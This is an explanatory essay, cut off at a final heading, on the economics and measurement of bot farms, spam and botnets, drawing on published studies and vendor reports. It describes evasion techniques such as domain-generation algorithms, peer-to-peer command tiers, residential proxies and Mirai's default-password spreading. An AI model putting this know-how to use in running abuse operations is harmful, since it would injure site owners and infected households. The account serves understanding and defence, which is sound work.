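# Bot farms and large-scale traffic abuse before generative AI: how common they were, what stopped them, and what cheap AI agents change

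## What is a bot farm, and when does running one pay?

A bot is a program that sends requests to Internet services without a person making each one. For example, a search engine runs a bot to fetch a newspaper's front page every few minutes. A bot farm is an organised operation that runs many bots, accounts or devices for gain or influence. Some customers are musicians who want to look more popular than they are. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang and colleagues, 2015), a survey of research on the criminal trade, describes services that offered ten thousand Twitter followers for between $40 and $214.

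The operator doesn't have to own the machines. A botnet is a set of malware-infected computers or other devices that one operator controls remotely. A family laptop that sends out pharmacy advertisements overnight may be part of one. A residential proxy relays traffic through a home Internet connection, so that the traffic appears to come from that household. A request from a rented server in one country can reach a shop's website through a home router in another, and the shop's log will show only the router's address.

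*Automated Threats to Web Applications*, published by the software-security non-profit OWASP, lists 21 kinds of bot abuse, including last-minute auction bidding and guessing voucher codes. Credential stuffing means trying usernames and passwords leaked from one service on other services. For example, if someone uses the same login for a hobby forum and a food-delivery app, and the forum's password list leaks, a bot can try that login on the app. Scraping means automatically copying content or data from websites, as a fare-comparison site does when it collects an airline's prices every hour. A fake account is one that an operator opens under an invented or borrowed identity, for example to post five-star reviews as a "customer".

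A language-model agent is a newer kind of program in which a language model, the technology behind chatbots, decides what steps to take and carries them out, for example in a browser. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) gives the everyday example of an assistant that books its owner's concert tickets.

### Wanted bots and unwanted people

Cloudflare is right that "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans," although it sells bot detection and has an interest in making the problem look subtle. Website owners want a good deal of automated traffic. A site that blocked every crawler would drop out of search results, and owners pay for uptime monitors, which are bots that request a page at regular intervals and alert the owner when it doesn't respond. Unwanted humans include workers whom fraudsters hire to click on advertisements by hand.

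The two groups differ in intent, and a single request reveals very little about it. Most of the abuse that OWASP catalogues misuses functions that work as designed, without exploiting any flaw in the software. When a credential-stuffing program submits a correct name and password, the login form receives the same two strings that the account's owner would have typed. A scraper's request for a page is also valid. The site's owner objects to what happens to the page afterward, and the server usually has no way of knowing whether one person will read it or a company will add it to a database.

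Control of a session can also pass from a person to software partway through. Lee and Elmore, in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, another Cloudflare publication, describe sessions in which a person browses a shop and then hands the checkout to an automated assistant. Classifying the visitor as human on the first page would be correct, but of little use by checkout.

Intent shows up better in the pattern across many requests. One failed login looks like a typing mistake, but fifty thousand from one address in an hour suggest abuse. Operators value residential proxies because they spread those attempts over thousands of households, so that each household's share looks like typing mistakes again. Honest operators can make the sorting easier by identifying their bots. Cloudflare counts a bot as "verified", according to Lee and Elmore, if it declares itself honestly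 and does not abuse the trust it has earned. This takes care of search engine crawlers, but the site owner still has to sort the undeclared traffic, which includes nearly all human visitors.

### The profit condition

A bot farm that works for money is subject to the same arithmetic as a mail-order business. Let N be the number of attempts: messages sent, passwords tried, accounts opened. Let p be the conversion rate, the share of attempts that end in a gain for the operator, and v the value of one such success. Each attempt costs c. The operator also carries a fixed cost F, for software and setting up, which stays the same however many attempts follow. The operation pays when

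N·p·v > N·c + F

Dividing both sides by N·v turns this into a condition on the conversion rate:

p > c/v + F/(N·v)

The last term shrinks as N grows. Suppose the fixed cost is $10,000 and a success is worth $50. Covering the fixed cost then takes 200 successes, which is 200 per million over a million attempts but only 0.2 per million over a billion. For large N, the break-even rate is therefore about c/v, the cost of one attempt divided by the value of one success.

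*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) compares junk mail with junk email, then measures spam's conversion rate directly by infiltrating a botnet called Storm. Posted advertising cost between $250 and $1,000 per thousand pieces to address, produce and deliver, and on average 2.15% of recipients responded. At the lower price, a million letters cost $250,000 and brought in 21,500 responses, or roughly $12 per response. At the higher price, each response cost about $47.

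At a profit of $50 a sale, posted advertising breaks even at 5,000 sales per million letters at the lower price and 20,000 at the higher one. The average campaign only just exceeds the higher figure, even if everyone who responds also buys. Bulk email delivery sold for under $80 per million messages, so email needed at most 1.6 sales per million to break even, or one buyer among 625,000 recipients.

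The value v is what the operator keeps, which is usually less than what the buyer pays. Spammers who advertised online pharmacies mostly worked on commission, usually around 40–50% according to Kanich and colleagues. A $50 profit is about what a spammer would earn on a $100 order at a 50% commission. At 40%, the same order would earn $40, and the break-even rate would rise to two sales per million.

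The best-known figure for spam's real conversion rate before 2008 was an anecdote. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2003 that Howard Carmack, the "Buffalo Spammer", had made sales on 0.036% of ten million messages for a herbal stimulant. That is 360 sales per million messages, or 225 times the break-even rate calculated above. One man's campaign is weak evidence, but with a margin that wide, the estimate could be far too high and the business would still be profitable.

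Much of a spammer's behaviour follows from this inequality. While p stays above c/v, each extra message adds to profit, so it makes sense to send more. Kanich and colleagues cite an economic model by Goodman and Rounthwaite which concludes that spammers should send as fast as possible. If p falls below c/v, each attempt loses money, and a larger N only increases the loss.

Some schemes need human work once a target responds, and c should include the cost of that work. Advance-fee fraud, such as the "Nigerian prince" letter, starts with automated messages, but a person then has to win the victim's trust. Thomas and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers sent automated replies to such scammers and found that a largely manual workforce answered within a day or two, during Nigerian office hours. Suppose one recipient in 10,000 writes back and each correspondence takes $5 of somebody's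 time. The labour then adds $0.0005 to the average cost of a message, about six times the price of sending it. Conversation is the expensive part of such schemes, which is one reason the cost of language-model agents matters.

The profit condition fits poorly when the aim is influence. Someone used over 25,000 fake accounts to drown out talk of fraud in Russia's parliamentary elections, and v in that case was whatever the sponsor thought suppressing that discussion was worth. The condition also counts only the operator's money, and a business with little revenue can impose large costs on others. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. That is about $100 of cost for every dollar of revenue.

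### A trade of specialists

In the 1990s, spammers had to collect addresses, send the mail, build the shop, stock the goods, take the payments and answer complaints themselves. By 2015, a dozen parties might share this work. Thomas and colleagues trace the sale of one imitation designer handbag, advertised on Twitter, through the whole chain.

The spammer begins by buying fake accounts in bulk. The account seller has already paid for proxies, so that the registrations do not all come from one IP address. The seller has also paid workers a dollar or two per thousand to solve CAPTCHAs (tests meant to be easy for people and hard for programs), and a supplier with a stock of foreign SIM cards to receive the confirmation texts. The spammer uses the accounts to post links to an online shop, whose web address and hosting come from other suppliers. The shop belongs to an affiliate programme, a business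 that takes the order, processes the card and arranges delivery from the manufacturer, then pays the spammer a commission.

The commission splits the risk between the programme, which pays the fixed cost of running a shop, and its affiliates, who pay for each attempt to find customers. The programme can take on thousands of affiliates, most of whom sell little or nothing, because it pays only those who bring in sales.

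Specialisation also turns fixed costs into running costs. Criminals who wanted to infect computers through their browsers once had to find software flaws and write code to exploit them. Later they could rent a server with a ready-made kit, Blackhole, for $50 a day. Renting reduces F, raises c slightly, and lets people with no particular skill enter the business.

Sellers advertise, which helps researchers. Thomas and colleagues gathered the prices below from earlier studies and sellers' offers. They are more than a decade old and are included only to show orders of magnitude.

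| What the specialist sold | Advertised price |
|---|---|
| Infected computers in the US or UK | $100–180 per thousand |
| Infected computers in the rest of Europe | $20–160 per thousand |
| Infected computers elsewhere | under $10 per thousand |
| Proxies | $25 a month for 150 addresses; $250 a month for 15,000–30,000 |
| Hotmail accounts | $4–30 per thousand |
| Twitter accounts | $1–20 per thousand |
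| Facebook accounts with a verified phone number | $80–400 per thousand |
| SIM cards for passing phone checks | $140–420 per thousand |

Stolen passwords are sold in the same markets. Researchers can use such listings to estimate most of c and the part of F that an operator can rent, and they can estimate v roughly from commission rates. The conversion rate is harder to estimate because it depends on how millions of strangers respond to a message and has no listed price, so researchers have to rely on experiments or leaked records.

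Advertised prices can also mislead. Many of the storefronts are scams or wildly overpriced; some sellers of solved CAPTCHAs asked more than ten times the going rate. A solved CAPTCHA works once, whereas a hijacked account works until its owner takes it back, so two items at the same price can have very different costs per attempt. Thomas and colleagues add that nobody had established how many criminals bought their inputs this way. *Plug and Prey?*, a later study of anonymous online markets, still treated it as an open question which parts of the chain were successfully sold. A price list shows what a newcomer would pay for an input, but an established gang that makes its own may pay less.

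### How a defence changes the sum

Every defence against a bot farm has to work on one of the five terms, and it matters which.

Spam filters lower p. With Carmack's 360 sales per million messages and a break-even rate of 1.6, a filter would have to stop more than 99.5% of the messages that would otherwise have produced a sale before the campaign lost money. A filter that stopped 90% would cut income by 90% and give the spammer good reason to send ten times as much. According to Kanich and colleagues, spammers responded to filters that examined message text by varying each message and sending more of them, and by 2008 estimates of the world's spam had passed 120 billion messages a day. Filtering helped users a great deal over those years, but it did not make spam unprofitable.

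Phone checks raise c. Thomas and colleagues describe technical protections against bulk registration as "financial barriers". Their best example is Google's requirement that new users confirm a phone number, which raised the black-market price from about $30 to $500 per thousand accounts. An account that earns its buyer ten cents before Google closes it is profitable at three cents but not at fifty. Sellers later found easier ways to get cheap foreign SIM cards, so such barriers need upkeep. Lists of known spamming addresses also raised the cost of sending spam, but when mail servers began refusing messages from spammers' own machines, the spammers moved to other people's. Kanich and colleagues credit those lists with driving the creation of the large botnets.

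An advertising network that refuses to pay for suspicious clicks lowers v, as does a bank that stops handling a fraudulent shop's card payments. Limits on how many requests one visitor may make keep N down, which matters most when the operator has a large fixed cost to recover. A takedown, meaning a legal or technical action that seizes or disables the systems an operation depends on, makes the operator pay F a second time. This sets back a gang that spent two years building a botnet far more than one that rents by the day, which may lose only the rest of that day's rental.

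## How much Internet traffic comes from bots?

Nobody can see all of the Internet's traffic, so every published share describes the customers of one company. The longest-running series comes from Imperva, a security firm now owned by the French technology group Thales. According to Thales' *Bad Bot Report* (2026), bots generated 53% of the web traffic the company observed in 2025, up from 51% in 2024. Thales classes 40% of the traffic as "bad bots", up from 37%, and the other 13% as harmless automation such as search engine crawlers.

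Thales's charts show that bad bots generated 40% of all traffic and other bots 13%, which together make up the 53% that was automated. By Thales's count, then, bad bots make up three quarters of automated traffic. The report's text is easy to misread because it gives the 53% and then continues, "Of that, 40 percent was generated by bad bots". Taken literally, that would make bad bots only 21% of all traffic. The engineering institution IET repeated the ambiguous sentence in *AI bots account for more than half of all web traffic*, while Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic* gave the shares correctly.

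The table shows the earlier years. The 2013 figures come from Imperva's *Looking back at a decade of fighting bad bots* (2023). The table leaves out 2014, because Imperva gives only part of the split, and 2015, because Thales's figures add up to 96%. Some rows add up to 101% because of rounding.

| Year | Bad bots | Other bots | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 24% | 19% | 57% |
| 2016 | 20% | 19% | 61% |
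| 2017 | 22% | 20% | 58% |
| 2018 | 20% | 18% | 62% |
| 2019 | 24% | 13% | 63% |
| 2020 | 26% | 15% | 59% |
| 2021 | 28% | 15% | 58% |
| 2022 | 30% | 17% | 53% |
| 2023 | 33% | 18% | 50% |
| 2024 | 37% | 14% | 49% |
| 2025 | 40% | 13% | 47% |

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so the 2022 row is the last one from before generative AI came into wide use. People's share of traffic fell by ten percentage points in the three years up to 2022 and by six in the three years after. Bad bots' share rose by six points in the earlier period and ten in the later one, but the share of other bots shrank in the later period. That decline is surprising because Thales counts AI crawlers among these harmless bots, and AI crawling grew rapidly in 2025. Part of the explanation may be that Thales treats some crawlers as bad bots, since nearly 9% of AI crawler sessions set off its bad-bot detection.

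### The "crossover" of June 2026

In June 2026 Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bot traffic had passed human traffic "for the first time in the Internet's history". Osmonbekov's *Fortune* article *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (2026) put the bots' share at 57.5% of webpage requests. SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026) was wrong to attribute almost the same percentage to "agentic bots" and to apply it to all web traffic. The 57.5% figure includes every kind of bot, from search crawlers to uptime monitors, and covers only requests for HTML, the files that hold a page's text and structure.

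Cloudflare's earlier figures suggest that this was probably not a first. Cloudflare (2025) reported that non-AI bots already made half of all HTML requests at the start of 2025, seven percentage points more than people did. The gap reached 25 points in early June. PPC Land's *AI crawlers now consume 4.2% of web traffic* gives averages for the year of 43.5% for people, 47.9% for non-AI bots, 4.5% for Google's main crawler and 4.2% for other AI bots. The bots' shares add up to about 57%, the same figure that Prince announced as a milestone the following June. Unless Cloudflare changed how it classifies visitors in between, bots had been ahead for most of 2025.

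The daily numbers also vary considerably. Thubron's *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet* gives a bot share of about 56%, down from as much as 62% within the previous week. Elkins (2026) reported for NBC News, in *Bot web traffic has overtaken human web traffic, data shows*, that Prince himself called the data "a bit messy".

Across all types of content, bots account for around 30% of web traffic, according to a Cloudflare estimate quoted in FlowingData's *Bots account for almost a third of web traffic* (2025). In June 2026, the same Cloudflare dashboard showed that people still made about two thirds of all requests, according to a hostile blog post, flyingpenguin's *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump*.

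Both shares can be right, because a bot can make fewer requests per page than a person's browser does. When someone opens a news article, the browser requests the page and then its pictures, fonts and scripts, which may be dozens of files. A scraper collecting only the text can stop after the page itself. If bots make 57% of page requests but only a third of all requests, each page a person opens must generate, on average, about 2.7 times as many total requests as each page a bot opens.

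Bots' share of requests is also different from their share of visitors. In IBM's *The web's top user?*, engineer Sandi Besen points out that one question to a research agent can set off 20 searches. Her colleague Rynne Whitnah adds that Google stores copies of some pages and serves them to readers itself, which probably lowers the human count.

Flyingpenguin calls Prince's claim a lie and a sales pitch for a Cloudflare product that charges crawlers for access. "Lie" seems too strong, since Prince linked to the dashboard where anyone could check the claim. The post's case against Prince's explanation, the growth of AI agents, is stronger. In 2025, at least, there were far too few agents for that explanation to hold. Visits that AI services made in response to a user's question grew more than fifteenfold that year, by Cloudflare's count, but crawling for training data was up to 32 times as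 large.

### Fast growth from a small base

The 2026 report from HUMAN Security, another seller of bot detection, covers more than a quadrillion interactions at around 1,200 customers during 2025, according to the newsletter article *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*. Automated traffic grew by 23% and human traffic by about 3%. Traffic from AI systems, which is part of the automated total, nearly tripled.

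The makeup of that AI traffic matters more than its growth:

| Kind of AI traffic | Share of AI traffic | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Crawlers collecting training data | 68% in 2025 | more than 2 times |
| Scrapers fetching data for immediate use | 32% in 2025 | 7 times |
| Agents carrying out tasks in a browser | 1.7% in December 2025 | nearly 80 times |

Osmonbekov's article leads with a 7,851% increase in agent traffic. If AI traffic as a whole tripled while agent traffic grew eightyfold, agents had made up roughly 0.06% of AI traffic a year earlier. Even after that growth, they accounted for about one in sixty AI requests, and AI requests are only part of automated traffic. The newsletter also attributes 69% of "automated traffic" to OpenAI, 16% to Meta and 11% to Anthropic. These must be shares of AI traffic, because otherwise three companies would generate nearly all automated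 traffic on the Internet.

The most recent figures come from DataDome, which analysed trillions of requests to more than 75,000 customer sites. Pogorelec (2026), in *Nearly two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot test*, reports that malicious bot traffic rose by 124% between July 2025 and June 2026, while human traffic rose by 13.2% and traffic from AI agents and crawlers by 82.3%. The rise in malicious traffic came from activities such as scraping and spam, while credential stuffing stayed flat. All bots and agents together made up 26.5% of DataDome's traffic, half the share that Thales reports.

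*AI Drives Surge in Bot and API Threats* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Akamai, which also sells protection, recorded a 300% increase in bot traffic in 2025, or a quadrupling. If bot traffic had quadrupled from Thales's figure of 51% of all traffic while human traffic held steady, its share would have reached about 80% by the end of the year. Thales measured 53%. Akamai's increase was mainly in online commerce, and it can't describe the web as a whole if Thales's figures are roughly right.

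### Why the companies disagree

Part of the gap comes from who the customers are, because the share of bot traffic varies widely by industry. Thales found that bad bots made up 62% of traffic to telecoms companies and Internet providers in 2025, but 24% of traffic to law and government sites. Humans made up 73% of traffic to gambling sites but only 16% of traffic to entertainment and arts sites, where harmless bots accounted for 55%. A company that signed up several large telecoms firms would therefore report a rise in bad bots even if nothing had changed on the Internet. Firms with a bot problem are also more likely to buy bot protection, which probably raises the reported share of bots.

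Companies also define "bad" differently. Thales includes programs that "extract data", so a retailer's bot that checks a competitor's prices can be counted with one that tries stolen passwords. HUMAN calls a scraper malicious if it disguises its identity, follows a known attack pattern or otherwise behaves suspiciously. Scraping accounts for 70.9% of bad bot traffic at DataDome, so the total would be much lower if most scraping were treated as a nuisance instead. Cloudflare blocked or otherwise acted on 6% of the traffic on its network in 2025, including requests its customers had simply chosen to refuse. This isn't the same measure as Thales's 40%, but the wide gap is a reason to be cautious about equating "bad" with "attack".

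These shares also depend on the unit counted. The companies mostly count requests, which gives a bot that makes thousands of requests in one visit more weight than counting sessions (whole visits) would. None of the shares is based on bytes. Counting bytes would make people's share much larger, because an evening of streamed film moves more data than a very large number of text pages.

Detection software mistakes some bots for people and some people for bots, so its errors can lower or raise the measured share of bot traffic. The method in *FP-Inconsistent* (2024), a study of bots that evade detection, cut successful evasion by 45–48%, so more than half of the bots that had escaped detection still did. It also wrongly flagged about 3% of traffic from real users. On a site where 60% of traffic is human, that error alone would add almost two percentage points to the bots' share. Nobody knows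 which error is larger in the published figures.

Thales says it widened its tracking of AI bots in 2025, so the rise it reports in AI-driven attacks is partly due to a change in what it counted.

All of these companies earn money from the problem they measure. Six of the eleven recommendations at the end of Thales's report name an Imperva product or service. This commercial interest probably has most effect on which true numbers the companies put in their headlines, such as whether they count HTML requests or all requests, and whether they cite the agents' 7,851% growth or their 1.7% share. I would not infer that the numbers are invented. Academic work is a limited check because researchers often take their base rate from these companies. For example, *FP-Inconsistent* opens with Imperva's figures for 2023.

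### A hundred websites with no human visitors

Bot traffic is hard to measure independently because testing a bot detector requires traffic that has already been correctly sorted into bots and people. In *Good Bot, Bad Bot* (2021), Li, Amin Azad and colleagues avoided this problem by building websites that no person had a reason to visit. They registered 100 domain names that had never existed before, so no old links or bookmarks led to them, and did not advertise the sites or submit them to search engines. Each site ran one of five common programs for publishing or administering websites, such as WordPress, and contained randomly generated text.

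The researchers recorded 26.4 million requests to the sites from 287,017 IP addresses between 24 January and 24 August 2020. Hostile requests began within minutes of a site going online.

The team classed a request as malicious if it was a login attempt or was for a file that had never existed on the site, such as a known back door. Nobody has a legitimate reason to make either kind of request to a brand-new site. By this test, 57% of requests were clearly malicious, 1.3% were benign and the other 41.7% were too limited or generic to classify. Most of the malicious requests were attempts to guess login details.

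The 57% is a share of requests, not bots. Only 76,396 of the addresses, or 27%, behaved in a clearly malicious way. The two shares differ because a few operations sent a very large number of requests. Two surges produced 40% of all the requests in the study. If both consisted entirely of login attempts, as the first one largely did, the malicious share of requests without them would have been about 28%. The number of addresses is also only a rough measure of the number of bots, since one bot can use many addresses, and about 70% of the addresses in the study were active for less than a day.

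The study provides a good measure of background bot traffic, which came to about 1,235 requests per site per day. Its sites had no tickets to hoard, prices to copy or customer accounts to steal, so they attracted only bots that probe any site they find. They also had no human traffic for comparison, so the study cannot show what share of ordinary web traffic is automated.

Background bots can make up a large share of a small website's traffic. Suppose a personal blog has 20 readers a day who each generate 40 requests, for a total of 800. The background bots would then account for 61% of the blog's traffic. At a shop with 20,000 such visitors a day, the same number of bot requests would be less than 0.2% of traffic, not counting bots that target its stock or customers. A large bot share can therefore mean either that a site is under attack or that it has few human visitors.

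*Good Bot, Bad Bot* also reports that only 13% of the malicious addresses detected by the decoys appeared on any of nine popular blocklists, and that most of the addresses in the study belonged to home Internet connections.

### The level before 2023

Estimates of bots' share of Internet traffic before generative AI differ by about a factor of three. The Dallas Express' *Bots surpass human traffic online, Cloudflare CEO says*, which reports on Cloudflare's data, puts it at roughly 20%. Barracuda's *Insights into the growing number of automated attacks* puts it at nearly two thirds for the first half of 2021. Imperva put it at 42% for all of 2021, with 27.7% from bad bots and 14.6% from good ones. There is no reliable way to average these estimates.

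Although these estimates disagree, they all show that bots already made up a substantial part of web traffic, at least a fifth on the lowest estimate and at least 37% in every Imperva year shown above. The share of traffic that Imperva classes as bad bots had been climbing since 2018 and reached 30.2% in 2022, according to its *Bad Bot Traffic Reaches Historic Level* (2023). Independent evidence from the decoy sites shows that in 2020 even an obscure public website could expect a steady stream of hostile requests.

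Bots had also produced more traffic than people before. Daily Hive reported that the human share in Imperva's data dipped to 49.3% in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. The human share was probably even lower in 2014, when harmless bots alone made up 36.3% of traffic. Imperva describes 2015 as the low point for bad bots, and Thales's chart shows them at 15% that year, so they must have made up more than 15% in 2014. Imperva suggests that more aggressive indexing by Bing and newer search engines was partly responsible for the high bot share, so a few companies' crawling decisions may have been enough to push human traffic below half.

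The record does not show how much of the rise after 2018 came from more abuse and how much from better detection or a different set of customers. It also contains no count of operators and little information about harm. For example, a program that guesses a million passwords adds a million bad requests to the total whether it breaks into a thousand accounts or none.

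## How were botnets built, and what did they earn?

Blocklists, the shared lists of known spamming addresses, pushed spammers from their own servers to other people's machines. According to Kreibich, Kanich and colleagues in *On the Spam Campaign Trail*, spammers first used open relays and open proxies, which were badly configured machines that forwarded traffic for anyone, and then computers they had infected themselves. When ten thousand infected computers send equal shares of the spam, one blocklist entry blocks only a ten-thousandth of it.

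Infected computers also ended up on blocklists. Kanich and colleagues checked 40,864 machines in the Storm botnet against one widely used list in the spring of 2008 and found 81% of them listed. Most of those were already on the list before the researchers saw them receive any orders. Of the machines listed later, half were added within an hour and a half. A listed machine could still reach mail servers that didn't use the list, but it was worth less, so a spam botnet needed a steady supply of newly infected computers. In the winter of 2007–08, 22% of Storm's message templates advertised drugs and another 22% were designed to infect more computers.

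### Keeping control of the machines

A botnet's operator has to get orders to thousands of computers whose owners switch them on and off, without depending on an address that somebody can seize. Early operators used Internet Relay Chat, a system of group chat rooms. Each infected computer joined a room and waited for the operator to type a command. This was easy to set up because the chat software already existed, but the whole botnet depended on one server, and an investigator who joined the room could often see the other members' addresses.

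Operators fixed the second problem first. *Your Botnet is My Botnet* (Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, 2009) reports that they switched to stripped-down chat servers or ordinary web servers, which revealed nothing to a visitor about the other bots. Most botnets in 2009 still relied on a central server of this kind.

Storm's authors tackled the dependence on one server. Their infected computers found each other through a peer-to-peer network, the technique that file-sharing programs use, in which every member holds a piece of the directory. Only the directory worked this way, though. The orders themselves passed through three tiers:

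- **Workers** sent the spam.
- **Proxies** carried messages between the workers and the operator's own machines.
- **Master servers**, of which there were very few, issued the orders and collected the results. The operator probably ran these directly, at hosting companies that ignore complaints.

Storm assigned the lower two roles automatically. After infecting a computer, it tested whether other machines on the Internet could connect to the computer. Reachable computers became proxies, and the rest, such as those behind a firewall, became workers. A worker looked up a proxy in the peer-to-peer directory and requested work. The proxy forwarded the request to a master server and returned message templates, lists of words to fill them with, and about 1,000 email addresses. The worker then composed a slightly different message for each address and reported which deliveries had succeeded.

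Kreibich and colleagues found that an average worker sent 152 messages a minute and stopped sending a little under four hours after its owner switched it on, which comes to about 35,000 messages per session.

The proxies hid the master servers from anyone who examined a worker. But Storm used any reachable computer it infected as a proxy, so outsiders could get into the network, as researchers did by infecting computers on purpose.

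Other malware authors kept central servers but made the servers' names hard to block. Torpig, a program that stole bank logins, calculated a list of website names from the date, so every infected computer tried the same names in the same order. If a registrar (a company that sells website names) suspended that week's name, the operator could register the next one.

But anyone who works out the formula can register the names first, as Stone-Gross's team did with Torpig in January 2009. Torpig's operators had not bought their names far ahead, so the team bought three weeks' worth, and the infected computers began reporting to the researchers. The team kept control for ten days, until the operators distributed a new version with a different formula.

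The developers of Conficker, a worm of the same period, made this kind of capture unaffordable. Its newer versions generated 50,000 domain names a day, and a defender had to own all of them to shut out the operator, who needed only one. Stone-Gross and colleagues estimated that, at $5 to $10 a name, this would cost the defender between $91.3 million and $182.5 million a year. The worm's developers could generate more names with a small change to the code.

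### How many machines are in a botnet?

Many published botnet sizes are counts of Internet addresses. The Torpig botnet provided a rare chance to check that method, because each infected computer sent an identifier derived mainly from its hard disk. Over ten days, Stone-Gross's team counted 182,800 infected machines and 1,247,642 addresses, or nearly seven addresses per machine.

The reason is that many Internet providers lend a customer an address for a limited time and then hand out another. One infected computer used 694 addresses in ten days. Because some providers change addresses more often than others, the error varies by country:

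| Country | Addresses | Infected machines | Addresses per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 383,077 | 46,508 | 8.2 |
| Germany | 325,816 | 24,413 | 13.3 |
| United States | 158,209 | 54,627 | 2.9 |

The United States had more Torpig-infected machines than any other country, but a map of IP addresses would have shown the infections mainly in Italy and Germany.

Counting addresses can also understate the number of infected machines, because computers in one office or household often share a single public address. The researchers found 9,336 infected machines behind 2,753 addresses. Over ten days, this undercount was much smaller than the overcount.

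Addresses give a good estimate of the number of machines over short periods. In any given hour, the number of addresses was within about 1.3% of the number of machines, since few computers change address that quickly. A report could have put Torpig's size at about 48,500 machines (those online at a typical moment), 183,000 (all those seen in ten days) or, by mistaking addresses for machines, 1.2 million. The number online at once matters most for sending spam or flooding a website, while the ten-day total matters more for theft, because a computer only has to be online once for a password to be stolen from it.

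### Cameras, routers and television boxes

After two decades of worms, desktop software came with automatic updates and other protections. But when the Mirai botnet appeared in 2016, many manufacturers of cameras, video recorders and home routers had adopted few of them. These devices stay on all day, and their owners rarely look at them.

Mirai spread by trying Internet addresses at random. When a device answered, the malware attempted up to ten logins from a list of 62 common or factory-set username and password combinations. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues tracked its growth by monitoring a block of 4.7 million addresses for unsolicited traffic. Random probes constantly reached those addresses, and a quirk in Mirai's probes let the researchers identify them.

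When the outbreak began on 1 August 2016, Mirai infected 834 devices in the first minute, about 11,000 in ten minutes and 64,500 in 20 hours. The number of infected devices levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 in September. It jumped to 600,000 at the end of November, when a new variant exploited a flaw in home routers, and had fallen to about 100,000 by late February 2017. For these figures, the team counted the addresses active at the start of each hour. Over the full seven months, they saw Mirai traffic from 55.4 million addresses, 92 times the peak hourly count.

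Mirai's design was simpler than Storm's. Ordinary central servers controlled its bots, and restarting a device removed the infection. The operators didn't need anything more sophisticated because so many devices were unprotected. After Mirai's author published the code at the end of September 2016, other people started their own versions, and Antonakakis and colleagues identified 33 sets of control servers with nothing in common.

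These operators used Mirai for distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines flood a target with traffic until it can no longer serve real visitors. The researchers counted more than 15,000 attacks in five months. Each device was weak, and about half of them searched for new victims at under 250 bytes a second. Together they hit the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs with more than 600 gigabits a second, one of the largest attacks recorded by then.

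Aisuru, a botnet of routers, cameras and similar devices that descends from Mirai, launched far larger attacks in 2025. Cloudflare measured one at 29.7 terabits a second in the third quarter and another, from Aisuru and a related botnet called Kimwolf, at 31.4 in the last quarter. The larger one lasted 35 seconds and was about 50 times the size of the attack on Krebs. Cloudflare's estimate of Aisuru's size, one to four million devices, is very rough. Kimwolf had infected around two million devices by early 2026, most of them cheap Android television boxes. If two million devices had taken part in the largest attack, each would have contributed about 16 megabits a second, compared with two or three for each of Mirai's. More machines and faster home connections probably both contributed to the increase in attack size.

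### Where residential proxies come from

Botnet operators can also earn money from infected devices without sending floods of traffic, which may alert the Internet provider. They can instead send a few extra web requests an hour through each device, which the household may never notice. Krebs reported in October 2025 that Aisuru's operators had started renting out hundreds of thousands of infected devices through residential proxy services.

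An older botnet, Torpig, opened two proxy channels on every computer it infected, and outsiders could reach about a fifth of those computers directly. Proxy customers pay for addresses that are not on blocklists. When Stone-Gross's team checked the 10,000 addresses that contacted them most often against a respected spam blocklist, fewer than 3% appeared there.

Malware is only one source of the home connections that proxy companies sell. Some people knowingly install an app that pays them to share their connection. Others install a free game or video player whose terms of use, which few of them have probably read, let a proxy company route traffic through their home. Some cheap television boxes come with proxy software already installed. Proxy buyers usually can't tell how a household's connection was obtained, and nobody has a reliable figure for how much of the supply comes from people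 who agreed to share theirs.

Kimwolf spread through this market. Some proxy services let customers' traffic reach other devices on the relay's home network, which the router would normally have shielded. Kimwolf's operators used that access to find and infect unprotected television boxes, which could then serve as proxies.

### The Storm experiment

Kanich and colleagues used Storm's proxies to measure spam's conversion rate, which nobody outside the trade had managed to do. In March and April 2008 they ran eight Storm proxies on computers under their control. Whenever a master server sent orders to the workers through one of these proxies, the team's software replaced the web addresses in the orders with the team's own. The workers then sent the spam they would have sent anyway, but some of it now led to websites the researchers had built.

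One was a near-exact copy of the online pharmacy that Storm advertised. Visitors could fill a shopping basket but got an error page when they clicked to check out. The researchers counted each such click as a sale, which slightly overcounts sales because some shoppers would have changed their minds or had their cards refused. The other site copied Storm's fake electronic postcards, which tricked people into installing the malware. The copy instead offered a harmless program that only reported that someone had run it.

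The team also had to remove visits by security companies and other researchers, whose software automatically follows links in spam. These visitors accounted for a tenth of the addresses that reached the pharmacy through a valid link, but they made 87% of the non-image requests.

| Stage | Pharmacy | Postcard | April Fool postcard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages assigned to workers | 347,590,389 | 83,655,479 | 40,135,487 |
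| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million | 10.1 million |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 3,827 | 2,721 |
| Attempted purchases, or programs run | 28 | 316 | 225 |
| Messages per success | 12.4 million | 265,000 | 178,000 |

Three quarters of the pharmacy messages never reached a mailbox provider's filters, because the address did not exist, the receiving server refused the sender, or something else went wrong. About one in 7,900 of the messages that servers accepted led to a visit. One visitor in 376 tried to buy something, for a total of 28, and 27 of them wanted a male-enhancement product.

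The researchers could not see how many messages reached an inbox, but they had added their own test accounts to the mailing lists. Gmail let through about one pharmacy message in 15,000, Yahoo one in 58,000 and Hotmail none. If every provider had filtered as well as Gmail, only about 24,000 of the 347.6 million messages would have reached an inbox, and nearly half of those would have had to lead to a visit, which isn't believable. Most of the visitors must have used mail services with weaker filters or looked in their spam folders.

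The results of the postcard campaign are more alarming than those of the pharmacy campaign. About one in 12 visitors to the postcard site downloaded and ran a program from a stranger. The researchers estimated from these figures that Storm's infection campaigns could add between 3,500 and 8,500 computers a day.

### Who could afford to send it?

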